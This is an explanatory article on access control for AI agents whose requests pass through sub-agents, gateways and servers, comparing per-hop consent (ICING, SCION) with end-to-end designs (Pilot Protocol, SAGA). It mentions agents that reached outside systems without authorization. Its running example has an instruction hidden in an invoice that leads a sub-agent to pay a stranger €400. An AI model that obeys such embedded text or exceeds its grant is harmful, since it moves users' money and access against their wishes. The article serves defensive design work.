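# Access Control for AI Agents When Every Intermediary Must Accept the Request

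## What an AI agent's access request passes through

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which requests to use a resource, such as a file, a database or a bank account, are granted. In the simplest case, one party makes a request and the party that holds the resource grants or refuses it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a goal in ordinary language, chooses actions towards it and carries them out through tools, such as a mail account or a payment service. Its requests usually pass through other agents, gateways and servers before they reach the tool. Any of these intermediaries could refuse a request, so a designer has to decide which of them may do so and what they would need to know to do it well. This is already a practical problem, since in 2026 AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorization.

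An intermediary is anything that handles the request between the requester and the resource, and a hop is each step from one party to the next. Designs range between two extremes. In per-hop acceptance, every intermediary must agree before the request goes on (a network can take this as far as requiring every carrier to consent to the path). In end-to-end addressing, the sender names the destination and the intermediaries forward the request without making an access decision of their own. A checker without the relevant facts adds delay and wrong refusals, and may add little safety.

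### From the model's choice to a request

A language model can only output text, so the program around it has to turn some of that text into a request to another machine to open a file or move money. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside software, describes the steps. The application that runs the model requests a list of tools from a tool server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The application then sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context, where it can influence the model's next choice.

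The problem starts at that last step, because the user's instruction and the text a tool returned are now in the same context.

Parties further along the chain receive much less. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the application and a server gets only the context it needs. This is sensible for privacy, but it means the server cannot read what the user asked for. A gateway may read even less. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, requests name the method and the tool in their headers, so a gateway can route a call without opening its body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that read only these headers could detect a call to a payment tool but not who would receive the money.

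The specification requires servers to implement "proper access controls" but leaves implementers to decide what counts as proper. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny tool calls.

### Alice's invoices

Suppose Alice is allowed to read her company's invoices and approve payments of up to €500. She asks her assistant, agent A, to total the unpaid invoices. A passes the job to a second agent, B. B calls a gateway, G, and G calls the finance server, F, which stores the invoices and can also make payments. In one of the invoices, someone has hidden an instruction for B to pay a stranger €400.

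Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, offer a vocabulary for such chains. Their review of 89 sources arranges the parties in a principal hierarchy, a principal being a person, organisation or program whose authority a request uses. The human user stands at layer 0 and is the source of legitimate authority. Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, sets policy and supplies credentials. The main agent is layer 2, its sub-agents are layer 3, and the tools themselves are layer 4. Applied to Alice, with the gateway added, the hierarchy looks like this:

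| Party | Role | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | User (layer 0) | Her own request, and whatever A reports back |
| Her company | Operator (layer 1) | Policies and credentials fixed in advance |
| A | Main agent (layer 2) | Alice's words and B's replies |
| B | Sub-agent (layer 3) | A's version of the job, and the invoices with the hidden text |
| G | Gateway | B's credential, the name of the tool, perhaps the arguments |
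| F | Finance server (layer 4) | The credential that arrives, the payee and the amount |

G has no layer of its own because the layers describe authority, not the message's route. Surapani and colleagues ask designers to keep two separate graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can flow. F appears in both because it needs protecting and is also the source of the poisoned invoice. A correct decision about the €400 needs both graphs, but nobody in the table has a reliable version of both. B has read the hidden text, but the text has misled it.

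The hierarchy is a way of organising the problem, and it shows how much the word "authorized" can leave unspecified. The review does not test the hierarchy by experiment.

### What it means for a request to be authorized

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. F may be certain that a call came from the company's agents without knowing whether Alice wanted a payment.

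*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) divides authorization more finely. A principal's authority covers all the resources it may use and effects it may produce. A permission is one allowed operation. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent for a task, under conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation go ahead. The €400 payment lies within Alice's authority, since she could have approved it herself, so a system that checks only authority would find nothing wrong. But the payment lies outside the grant, because she asked for a total, and it has no approval.

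Their survey also distinguishes information that may inform a decision from information that may grant authority. For example, an invoice is good evidence of what a supplier claims to be owed, but it cannot authorize a payment, however official its wording.

There are two old ways of recording who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define an access control list as the list of principals authorized to have access to an object, and a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. A guard with a list has to know who is at the door. A guard who takes tickets only has to know that the ticket is real. The difference is more than one of bookkeeping, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved for formal models of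 the two. (The Model Context Protocol uses "capabilities" for something else, the features that a client or server supports.)

An agent usually presents a service with an access token, a credential that specifies what its holder may do. The token's audience is the service the issuer made it for. Relying on such credentials creates two hazards. One is replay, in which someone resends a previously valid request or credential. The other is that revocation, the withdrawal of authority already granted, may reach some services late.

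An identifier, by contrast, does not prove that the caller has permission to use what it identifies. For example, a tool server might return a reference to a shopping cart. If the server authenticates its callers, Model Context Protocol describes that reference as "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the cart.

Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another party, who may pass it on again. The ordered record of these steps is the delegation chain. Attenuation means narrowing the authority at each step so that no later holder can widen it, which some tokens can enforce cryptographically. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat attenuation as the defining constraint on delegated identity. They find no deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain of several hops, though they judge that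 OAuth 2.0, the common framework for issuing access tokens, handles one hop well. Many organisations may not support even one hop. The report cites a survey in which 45.6% ran their agents on shared API keys, secret strings that look the same to a service whoever presents them. If A and B share such a key, F cannot tell which agent is calling or on whose behalf.

### The confused deputy

The failure in Alice's case is called the confused deputy problem, a name older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system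 confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and its user's rights, rather than to any line of code. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. It could have rejected certain file names, but somebody would have had to update the list for each new sensitive file, and some users had good reason to write in that directory. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

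Hardy's own remedy was to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

Agents fit the pattern closely. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a tool server that acts with its own credentials for many callers as being in "the classic confused-deputy position". Surapani and colleagues work through an invoice case much like Alice's. A user asks for a summary, but a message in the inbox contains a payment request. The main agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the last service receives a valid credential and pays. The scenario is constructed rather than a recorded attack, but each step in it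 is ordinary. Surapani and colleagues also list what is new since Hardy: the agent's choice is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, the authority is spread over several parties, and the hostile request arrives as content in a document. The last seems the most serious, because Hardy's user had to run the compiler, while the stranger who wrote Alice's invoice needs no account on any of her company's systems.

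Capabilities would protect Alice if B received one only for reading invoices, because then no wording in an invoice could produce a payment. If B received a general capability to pay, the hidden text could lead B to use it, and F would accept it as genuine. The protection depends on the capability being narrow, which is easy to arrange when Alice wants a total. It is much harder when she asks A to pay whatever is due, because some power to pay must then pass down the chain, with limits on payees as well as amounts. Even narrow permissions may cause harm when combined.

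### Checking every access

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check authority for every access to every object. They conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Their related principles say that a system should refuse access unless something permits it, and that every program should run with the least privilege its job requires.

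Complete mediation ensures that no request can bypass the access check. It does not require more than one check or ensure that a check is based on enough information. For example, if F checks every payment against Alice's €500 limit, no payment can bypass F, but F still pays the €400 because it is within the limit.

A policy enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks a request according to a policy. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put one, from a guard beside the model to the resource itself, and find a recurring trade-off. An enforcement point near the model has plenty of context about the task, but calls made by another route may bypass it. One near the resource is a strong barrier, but often the only information available there is who holds the credential. The researchers therefore recommend enforcing policy at several layers. For example, a gateway can check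 a token while a guard near the agent checks the call against the task.

### Acceptors in series

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a request must pass five acceptors and that each wrongly refuses 2% of good requests, independently of the others. About 90% of good requests (0.98⁵) would pass all five. With ten acceptors, about 82% would pass.

Suppose each acceptor also catches 80% of bad requests, again independently. A bad request gets through only if all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%. Blocking nearly all bad requests is well worth losing a tenth of the good ones.

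The benefit of requiring five acceptors depends on their making mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same false evidence, they all miss the same requests, and 20% of bad requests get through, exactly as with one acceptor. Even if only one bad request in ten carries evidence that fools all five, while each acceptor still misses 20% overall and its other mistakes are independent, about 10% get through. That is some three hundred times the 0.03% that would get through if all their mistakes were independent.

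Alice's payment is a case of shared evidence. If B, G and F each inspect the same token, containing the claim that the bearer acts for Alice with a limit of €500, all three read it correctly and accept the payment. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that two keys are safer than one because different programs, organisations or people can be put in charge of them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the protection. Three inspections of the same token lack this benefit because they are equivalent to using one key.

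### Questions for any design

A design may give a veto to every intermediary, to the two endpoints, or to a person. The number of vetoes matters less than whether anyone who has one can find out that Alice asked only for a total.

Authority may also widen along the way. A may describe the job vaguely to B, and B may hold credentials that A never chose. Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so a check for this has to cover the whole chain.

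Revoking access is awkward even on a single computer. Saltzer and Schroeder note that cutting off a user mid-task may cause severe disruption, but letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the data turn out to be sensitive. Agents add a further difficulty because B may carry on after A has changed its plan.

The remaining question is cost, which includes time, wrongly refused requests, and the attention of any person who has to approve things.

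We can compare arrangements by asking who is asked to accept the €400 payment, what they can see, and whether the money leaves the account. In the simplest arrangement, B holds a credential with all of Alice's authority and G only forwards the request, so only F is asked to accept it. F sees a valid credential and an amount under the limit, and the payment goes through.

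## ICING: a network in which every carrier must consent to the path

The Internet comes close to pure end-to-end addressing. A sender writes the receiver's address on a packet, a small block of data, and passes it to the nearest network. Each network on the way picks the next one. The sender needs nobody's permission, not even the receiver's. SCION Association (2024), which promotes an alternative design, counted 76,123 separately run networks in June 2024 and points out that neither the sending nor the receiving network can decide which other networks carry its traffic.

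Computer scientists at several American universities published ICING, a network design, between 2009 and 2011. ICING does not let a packet travel until every carrier on its path has agreed to the whole path, which is about as far as per-hop acceptance can go. The designers built it and measured its overhead.

### Why the Internet does not ask its carriers

The usual justification for a permissive network is the end-to-end argument, which Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out in the early 1980s. Their main example was copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet on every link, a disk or memory error at either end can still corrupt the file, so the two ends have to compare the finished copy with the original anyway. Checks inside the network may save time, but they cannot replace that final comparison. Functions that depend on what the ends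 know therefore belong at the ends, and the network can stay simple. This also lets people launch new applications without asking any carrier for permission.

The argument works well for functions that the ends can complete by themselves, but a receiver cannot fully refuse traffic by itself. It can discard a flood of unwanted packets only after they have arrived and filled its connection.

In the 2000s several groups proposed letting receivers refuse traffic earlier. In a "default-off" network, nobody can reach a host without the host's permission. With network capabilities, a sender gets a token from the receiver and attaches it to its packets so that routers can tell wanted traffic from the rest. These tokens resemble Hardy's capabilities but authorize sending packets instead of writing files. They record that the receiver wants the traffic, but not which route it should take or whether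 the carriers agree.

Carriers and receivers may care a lot about the route. *A policy framework for the future Internet* (Seehra, Naous and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a woman sending work email from a hotel. She wants a fast and reliable path, while the hotel wants the cheapest one. The hotel's provider would like to block all outgoing mail because it might be spam. Her company's mail server will accept mail only from employees, and only after it has passed through an outside virus scanner. These are all reasonable wishes about one's own equipment or messages, but they conflict.

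Seehra and colleagues compared eleven kinds of proposal and found that each gave control to some parties but not others. They did not want to commit to one subset, so they adopted this principle: "A communication should be allowed if, and only if, all participants approve." The participants are the sender, the receiver, the carriers and any other intermediaries. Governments and other outsiders get no veto in the network itself and must use other means, such as the law.

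### Asking for consent

ICING is the mechanism for that principle. Naous, Walfish and colleagues, in *Verifying and enforcing network paths with ICING* (2011), define the two properties it has to provide:

- **Path consent:** before a communication starts, every party on the path, including the sender and receiver, has agreed to the use of the whole path, either itself or through a delegate.
- **Path compliance:** on receiving a packet, every party can verify that it or its delegate approved the path named in the packet, and that all the earlier parties have already forwarded the packet in the right order.

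A node is a machine that takes part in the protocol. It may be a computer at either end or a forwarding machine at the entrance to a carrier's network. The sender first chooses a path, which is a list of nodes with a tag for each. The tag is a 32-bit label that specifies how the node should treat the packet, such as which customer to bill or which outgoing link to use. Finding a path is a separate problem, which the sender might solve by looking one up in a directory or buying access from a distant carrier.

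The sender then submits the proposed path to each carrier's consent server, an ordinary computer that holds the carrier's policy and is separate from the fast forwarding hardware. The server can also consider whether the sender has logged in or paid its bill. If the path is acceptable, the server returns a proof of consent, which it computes from the path and an expiry time using a secret key shared with the carrier's node. A proof for one path doesn't work for any other, because changing a single node or tag changes the proof required.

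Each carrier decides whether to consent to a path before it sees any data. Its consent covers the route and how packets are handled, but not what they contain. If Alice's agents worked over such a network, every carrier could properly consent and the €400 would still reach the stranger.

### Checking the packet at each node

Consent given in advance would be of little use if packets could then leave the approved path. Public-key signatures are too slow for the Internet's main links, where a router has very little time for each packet, so having each node sign every packet as it passes is not a practical way to enforce the path.

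ICING uses message authentication codes instead. A message authentication code is a short value computed from a message and a secret key, and another holder of the key can recompute it to check that the message is genuine. Every pair of nodes on a path therefore needs a shared key, but nobody could hand out keys for every pair of nodes on the Internet. ICING avoids this problem by using each node's public key as its name. Two nodes can then compute the same secret without exchanging a message, each by combining its own private key with the other's name.

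Take a path with a sender N0, two carriers N1 and N2, and a receiver N3. The packet carries one slot, called a verifier, for each node after the sender. The sender uses N1's proof of consent to compute an authenticator A1, which ties the consent to this particular path and packet, and computes A2 and A3 likewise. It also computes a proof of provenance for each node, which is a message authentication code under the key that it shares with that node. Let P01 stand for the proof from N0 to N1, P12 for the proof from N1 to N2, and so on. The slots then change as the packet travels:

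| Packet leaves | N1's slot | N2's slot | N3's slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0 (sender) | A1 ⊕ P01 | A2 ⊕ P02 | A3 ⊕ P03 |
| N1 | already checked | A2 ⊕ P02 ⊕ P12 | A3 ⊕ P03 ⊕ P13 |
| N2 | already checked | already checked | A3 ⊕ P03 ⊕ P13 ⊕ P23 |

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation that combines two strings of bits into one of the same length. When the packet reaches N2, N2 recomputes the proof of consent from the path in the packet and the key it shares with its consent server, without looking up any record of what its carrier agreed to. It derives A2 from the proof, recomputes P02 and P12, XORs them with A2 and compares the result with its slot. If they differ, N2 drops the packet. Otherwise, it adds P23 to N3's slot and forwards the packet.

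If N0 skips N1 and sends the packet straight to N2, N2's slot will lack P12. N0 cannot supply P12 because only N1 and N2 can compute the key for it. The check fails, and N2 drops the packet.

XOR keeps the header small. With separate fields, every node would need a proof from every node before it, so the number of proofs would grow with the square of the path length. A path of five nodes has ten proofs of provenance and four authenticators. At 12 bytes each, they would take up 168 bytes separately, but combined they fit in four 12-byte slots, or 48 bytes. For twenty nodes, combining them reduces the total from 2,508 bytes to 228. Naous and colleagues cite an earlier proof that combining the codes does not make tampering more likely to succeed. However, a node that finds a mismatch should drop the packet but cannot tell which component was wrong or which node was at fault.

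### What the checks cost

The whole header contains a little more than the combined codes. Thirteen bytes are the same for any path. The sender's entry takes 24 bytes, for its name and tag. Every other node takes 42, made up of the same 24 plus 18 for its verifier, which includes an expiry time and a quick check as well as the combined code. For a path of five nodes including the sender, the header is

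13 + 24 + 4 × 42 = 205 bytes.

For a path of five nodes, an ICING header takes 205 bytes, compared with 20 for an ordinary Internet Protocol (IP) header. Naous and colleagues added the 185-byte difference to each of the 37.6 million packets in a recorded sample of about 15 minutes of traffic, which increased total traffic by 23.3%. They describe five nodes as a pessimistic estimate of the average path length, but their 2009 report on the design used an average of seven. By the same arithmetic, seven nodes would mean a header of 289 bytes and about 34% more traffic.

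The group also built a forwarder on NetFPGA, a programmable circuit board for network research. Its throughput never fell below 3.2 Gbit/s, compared with 4 Gbit/s for the reference IP router on the same board. It used 54% more logic gates, or 93% more per unit of throughput. This probably overstates the gap with commercial equipment, because the reference router had a routing table of only 32 entries and no packet filtering. But the prototype did not expire proofs or handle error packets, although Naous and colleagues did not expect these functions to change the results. Their view that ICING could run at 100 Gbit/s is an extrapolation to custom chips.

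One consent server could produce about 248,000 proofs of consent a second for seven-node paths, a rate comparable to that of a fast DNS server. Computing a new shared key is much slower, at about 4 milliseconds, so nodes store the keys they have computed. An attacker could try to exhaust a node by sending packets with invented node names that force it to compute new keys. The quick check, which uses a four-byte value derived from the proof of consent, lets the node discard nearly all such packets before it computes a key.

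The proofs-per-second figure measures only computation, not the time a sender spends waiting for several carriers to answer. *Network Security Via Explicit Consent* (Naous, Walfish and colleagues, 2009) reports the closest thing to a test of that wait. An earlier prototype ran on machines in Houston, Los Angeles and New York over Internet2, an American research network, and obtaining a path and its proofs accounted for only 3.4% of the first packet's delay. However, a single server answered for all three carriers, so the trial shows little about what happens when several independent organisations have to reply.

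Much of ICING's overhead comes from assuming that participants don't have to trust each other and that there is no central authority. Naous and colleagues suggest ways to reduce it if these assumptions are relaxed. A central authority could replace the long names with short ones, nodes could check only a sample of packets, or they could remember each flow so that packets don't have to carry the full path. A company that runs every hop of its agents' requests can already relax these assumptions. It also sends far fewer requests than a backbone router handles packets, so the cryptographic overhead would hardly matter, and the difficulty would be giving the intermediaries something useful to check.

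### What a proved path leaves open

A node can verify where a packet has been but cannot control where it goes next. In the 2009 report's example, carrier B agrees to carry traffic from carrier A to carrier C and on to destination D, but would refuse traffic for another destination, D′. If A, C and D′ conspire, A can label the packet for D, B will pass it on, and C can hand it to D′. B may even bill D for it. However, under ICING an honest node further along the path will refuse a packet that skipped an earlier honest node.

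Carriers can also copy packets and send the copies elsewhere, or pass packets through machines that do not appear on the path. Proofs of provenance cannot rule this out, because each one shows only that a named node handled the packet. In practice the sender has to choose carriers it trusts not to leak, which is still better than having no choice of carriers.

ICING's most important limit for access control is that it cannot prove a service did its work. If a receiver requires its mail to pass through a virus scanner, ICING can prove that the packets went through the scanner's node, but not that anything scanned them. Likewise, a gateway's signature on an agent's request shows that the request passed through the gateway, but not that anyone examined it properly.

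Some policies are hard to express in ICING. A carrier can refuse paths that include a known bad party, but a party at the edge of the network can generate a new key, and with it a new name, at any time. The carrier may then have to block the bad party's provider, which also blocks the provider's other customers. ICING also gives a yes-or-no answer and does not limit how much traffic a sender may send once it has consent. A carrier that has consented can still drop the packets.

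ICING only partly prevents replay. Each packet has a counter, so a node can keep a small list of packets it has seen and reject repeats. But an attacker could overwhelm that list by collecting packets from many flows and resending each only a few times while the proofs are still valid. Naous and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Consent to request consent

If no packet can travel without consent, the request for consent cannot travel either.

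In the 2009 report's solution, each carrier sets up a special entry point that connects only to its consent server. The carrier publishes the key for this entry point in the naming system, so anyone can create a valid proof for reaching the server. Publishing the key is otherwise harmless because traffic that uses it can't reach anything else. ICING can also run as an overlay, a network built on top of the existing Internet. The problem doesn't arise there because the ordinary Internet carries the requests.

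In both cases something has to accept messages from strangers, and attackers can flood it. Naous and colleagues suggest hosting the public consent server with a company that specialises in absorbing such attacks, and giving known users such as employees a separate entry point with its own share of capacity. These measures protect people the receiver already knows, but a newcomer with a legitimate request still has to compete with the attackers' messages for capacity.

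### Why carriers give their consent away

A large carrier handles too many flows to approve each one, and usually has no interest in doing so, so ICING lets it delegate consent. Each proof of consent is created with a secret key specific to one tag at one node. A carrier can give this key to a customer, which can then issue proofs for its own traffic on the carrier's behalf without contacting the carrier.

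Carriers can delegate tags in blocks. A node derives its tag keys from a single master key, one bit of the tag at a time, using a one-way function. The holder of the key for a 24-bit prefix can derive the keys for all 256 tags that begin with it and can pass on any smaller block, but cannot derive the key for a larger one. The key derivation therefore enforces attenuation in the sense of the previous section.

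A carrier can limit a delegated key to particular tags but not to particular paths, so whoever holds a tag's key can approve any path through that tag. The carrier still controls what the tag does, such as which links it can reach and at what priority, but no longer decides which senders or destinations use it. To withdraw access, the carrier can replace the key for a tag or a block, which cancels every proof issued under the old key, including legitimate ones. Otherwise, it must wait for the proofs to expire. Naous and colleagues expected carriers to measure expiry in units of between a few seconds and several minutes.

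This lets someone with better information make the decision. For example, an enterprise flooded with unwanted traffic can buy a block of tags from a distant carrier and issue proofs only to senders who have logged in. The carrier's equipment then stops everyone else's traffic long before it reaches the enterprise's connection. The carrier could not make this decision well by itself because it does not know who the enterprise's users are.

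Delegation also lets a carrier consent to traffic long before it is sent. In the 2009 design, a computer that joins the network may receive keys that let it approve its own traffic across a slice of a backbone network. Each packet still carries every carrier's consent, and every node still checks it, but the carrier that sold the slice may have made its only real decision months earlier, at the time of the sale.

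### Do universal vetoes restrict communication?

Seehra and colleagues raise the objection that their own design might lead to an "Internet dystopia" in which no paths are available, because everyone on a path can reject it.

They think this unlikely because the wish to be connected is strong, and they consider the policies that ICING makes possible fairer. They also expect economic and social pressure to limit which policies anyone adopts. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes, already lets a carrier choose a route based on every network along it, but carriers rarely consider networks beyond the first hop.

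In their 2011 paper, Naous and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that carriers already have this power. Any carrier can drop, delay or corrupt the packets that pass through it, and carriers have sometimes cut connections with each other to gain an advantage in contract negotiations. Under ICING, the two ends would have several paths and carriers to choose from, which could create competition. The 2009 report adds that carriers refuse traffic silently today, whereas under ICING they decide before the traffic flows, so the sender can avoid a carrier that would drop it.

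The point about silence seems right, and it is a real advantage of the design. The other arguments are weaker. Carriers already have a veto, but they know little about the traffic they might use it on. ICING would show them the whole path in advance and enforce their decision. Seehra and colleagues suggest, for example, that a carrier could accept only traffic passing through friendly countries. Such policies are hard to enforce today and may become common if ICING makes enforcement easy. We can't infer much about this from BGP, because precise refusal is hard there.

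A default-off network blocks traffic until every carrier on the path consents, whereas today's Internet forwards it by default. A broken consent server or an operator who never answers therefore has the same effect as a refusal. Delegation and stored backup paths reduce this risk. Competition between carriers helps only where a second path exists, and someone in a hotel room may have just one.

Seehra and colleagues concede that a veto for everyone "may be overkill", but they kept it because they could find no weaker rule that would satisfy all the parties. That is a fair reason to build a general mechanism but a weak reason to use every veto it provides. The disagreement is about how carriers would behave, and no network has run ICING on a large enough scale to settle it.

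### NEBULA, SCION and access decisions based on paths

ICING was next used in NEBULA, one of four projects that the US National Science Foundation funded in 2010 to design a future Internet. NEBULA was to connect data centres through a highly reliable core, and it required every party to a communication to agree to take part. According to *Security and Privacy Analysis of NSF Future Internet Architectures* (Ambrosin, Compagno and colleagues, 2016), the project considered several designs for carrying packets, chose ICING as the most suitable and included it in its Zodiac prototype. In 2015 the foundation began a second phase to support trials and testbeds, in which it continued the other three projects but not NEBULA.

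Researchers kept looking for more efficient ways to prove a path. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *What's (Not) Validating Network Paths*, found surprisingly few designs that both enforce a path and verify it, and concluded that those after ICING gave up some security to gain efficiency. Other researchers worked on privacy, because ICING writes the full path into every packet and shows it to every consent server. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Network Path Validation* notes that network operators tend to regard the layout of their networks as sensitive, and proposes a protocol that reveals as little of the path as possible. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) pursue the same aim in *StealthPath*, for networks in which senders choose their paths.

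The best-known network of that kind is SCION, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed. *Path Dynamics in a Deployed Path-Aware Network* (2025) explains that SCION's networks continually send out messages to discover routes, and each network adds signed information about its own hop. This produces a supply of approved path segments. The sender puts a complete path in the header of each packet. *SCION Data Plane* (de Kater, Rustignoli and colleagues, 2026), an informational draft and not a standard, describes how routers then handle these packets. The copy hosted by the IETF, the Internet's main standards body, defines "path authorization" to mean that senders can use only paths that the networks have constructed and authorized.

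SCION requires a weaker form of consent than ICING. Its networks approve path segments in advance for general use, so a sender can choose among them without asking each carrier to approve a particular path.

An extension called EPIC brings SCION closer to ICING by having routers check every packet at every hop (Legner, Klenze and colleagues, 2020). *FABRID* (2023), a later proposal for choosing routes by the properties of their routers, explains that the sender includes a separate code for each network on the path. The router at each network's border uses the code to authenticate the sender, then replaces it with a new value as evidence that the packet passed through. *FABRID* says the endpoints can verify this evidence. In ICING, each carrier also verifies that the packet passed through all the carriers before it.

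SCION is in commercial use on a modest scale. Switch, which has supported its development since 2015, sells SCION connections as a service, and early adopters have deployed the core components, according to a draft from IETF (2024). Proof of the path taken appears to be less mature, since a SCION Association draft on research questions includes "proof of transit". ICING's designers describe two deployments of their own system, the Internet2 trial and an overlay on virtual machines rented from Amazon.

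Some later work still focuses on paths but does not give every carrier a veto. Blarer, Kwon and colleagues (2022), in *Consent Routing*, look for paths that both ends of a communication trust. Others let the resource's owner decide, using the path as one piece of evidence, without requiring the carriers' consent. Brown proposes risk scores based on the network path, because a stolen credential can make an attacker look like a legitimate user. Kwon, Modanese and colleagues (2025), in *Path-Aware Access Control*, propose granting access according to the attributes of the networks in between.

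## Pilot Protocol and SAGA: agent addresses with consent at the two ends

ICING requires every carrier to consent to the path, but two recent designs for AI agents, Pilot Protocol and SAGA, require consent only from the two agents at the ends or their owners. Each agent has a lasting address or name, and the carriers forward whatever they receive. Pilot Protocol is a proposed network layer for agents. SAGA, a research system from Northeastern University, also limits how often and for how long an accepted agent may contact the other. Both designs need a central directory to introduce the agents to each other.

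### Why an agent needs its own address

A web service usually has a fixed Internet address, but an agent may run on a laptop or move to another machine halfway through a job. It may also sit behind a router that uses network address translation (NAT) to share one public address among many devices, which usually prevents outsiders from opening a connection to the agent. Teodor, in *Problem Statement* (2026), estimates without giving a source that 88% of real network environments involve some form of NAT.

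Current protocols such as A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, identify an agent by a web address. That address belongs to the host, so an agent loses its identity when it moves to another host. Teodor wants agents to keep their identity when they move, and wants bilateral consent, meaning that neither agent can reach the other until both have agreed.

### Pilot's addresses, registry and handshake

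*Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026) specifies a network that meets these requirements and runs on top of the existing Internet. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard, dated 6 April 2026 and expiring on 8 October 2026.

A Pilot address is a 48-bit number. The first 16 bits identify a network, and the other 32 identify an agent within it. Every agent belongs to network 0, the backbone, and the other networks are groups with their own membership rules. The draft is still rough here, since it writes the 32-bit part as twelve hexadecimal digits, which represent 48 bits.

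A central server called the registry assigns each agent a virtual address and stores its public key and current location, meaning its ordinary IP address and port. An agent that moves keeps its virtual address, provided it has saved its keys. Another server, the beacon, helps agents behind NAT connect. It instructs the two agents to send each other a packet at the same moment, which opens a way through most routers. If this fails, the beacon relays their packets without making any access decision.

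Pilot adds 70 bytes to an encrypted packet, on top of 28 bytes of ordinary headers. This overhead stays the same no matter how many carriers handle the packet, while ICING's header grows with every node on the path.

Before two agents can talk, they complete a trust handshake. One sends a request with a short justification, and the other side's operator approves or rejects it. The system approves the pair automatically if both agents have independently requested trust, or if both belong to any network other than the backbone. The registry records the pair, which lasts until one side revokes it. The registry discloses a private agent's location only to agents that have a trust pair or share a network with it.

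The shortcut for shared networks could remove most of the consent in practice. Alice's company would probably put A, B, G and F in one network for convenience. They would then not have to approve each other, and whoever admits members to the network would make the only real decision.

Pilot also requires a lot of trust in its registry, which supplies each agent's key pair. Teodor acknowledges that an attacker who took over the registry could impersonate agents by redirecting addresses or replacing public keys, and leaves a distributed registry to future work. So Pilot removes the carriers' veto but gives the registry a lot of power over who can talk to whom.

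Letting an agent answer handshakes itself is another weak point. Teodor concedes that hidden instructions could lead the agent to approve a peer it should reject, and describes the trust model as "a mechanism, not a policy".

### SAGA's registration and contact policy

In SAGA, the agent's owner writes the policy in advance, so no one can persuade the agent to accept a new caller by sending it a message. Syros, Suri and colleagues built a working version (*SAGA*, 2025) and presented the design at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference. SAGA's central service, the Provider, keeps a registry of users and agents and controls access by enforcing the owners' policies (*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, 2026).

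The agent's owner first registers with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that they are human. This check is meant to stop an agent from registering copies of itself. The owner then generates the agent's keys and signs its network location and public keys. The owner uploads these to the Provider with a contact policy and a batch of public one-time keys. The agent keeps the matching private keys on its own device.

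This gives the Provider less power than Pilot's registry has. The Provider never holds the agents' private keys, and a caller can check the owner's signature on the information the Provider returns. An independent certificate authority is supposed to certify the owner's key, but in the tested prototype it was part of the Provider. SAGA assumes that every agent has a public IP address, which avoids the NAT problem that Pilot is designed to solve.

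The contact policy is a list of rules about which agents may make contact and how many one-time keys each may receive. For example, an owner might allow ten keys to any calendar agent at a particular company but fifteen to one colleague's calendar agent. If several rules match an agent, the most specific one applies, and an agent that matches no rule gets no key.

### From a one-time key to a token

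Suppose agent A wants to contact agent B:

1. A sends B's name to the Provider. The Provider checks B's contact policy and the number of keys A has left. If A qualifies, the Provider returns B's location, its public keys and a single one-time key, and reduces A's allowance by one.
2. A verifies the signatures of B's owner and connects to B over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Each agent checks the other's certificate, and A presents the one-time key.
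3. The two agents compute a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its textbook form, B holds the one-time private key *x* and A holds its own private key *y*. The matching public keys are gˣ and gʸ, computed modulo a large prime. B raises A's public key to the power *x*, A raises B's to the power *y*, and both arrive at gˣʸ. Someone who has only the public keys cannot feasibly compute this.
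4. B uses a key derived from the secret to encrypt an access token, and sends it to A. The token contains a random number, its time of issue, its expiry time, the maximum number of requests and A's public access-control key.
5. A attaches the token to every later request. B checks that the token belongs to A, has not expired and has requests left. The Provider takes no part in these exchanges.

The two limits multiply, so an allowance of fifteen keys and ten requests per token lets A make at most 150 requests before B's owner has to allow more. With a higher limit per token, A contacts the Provider less often, but a hijacked agent has more requests to misuse.

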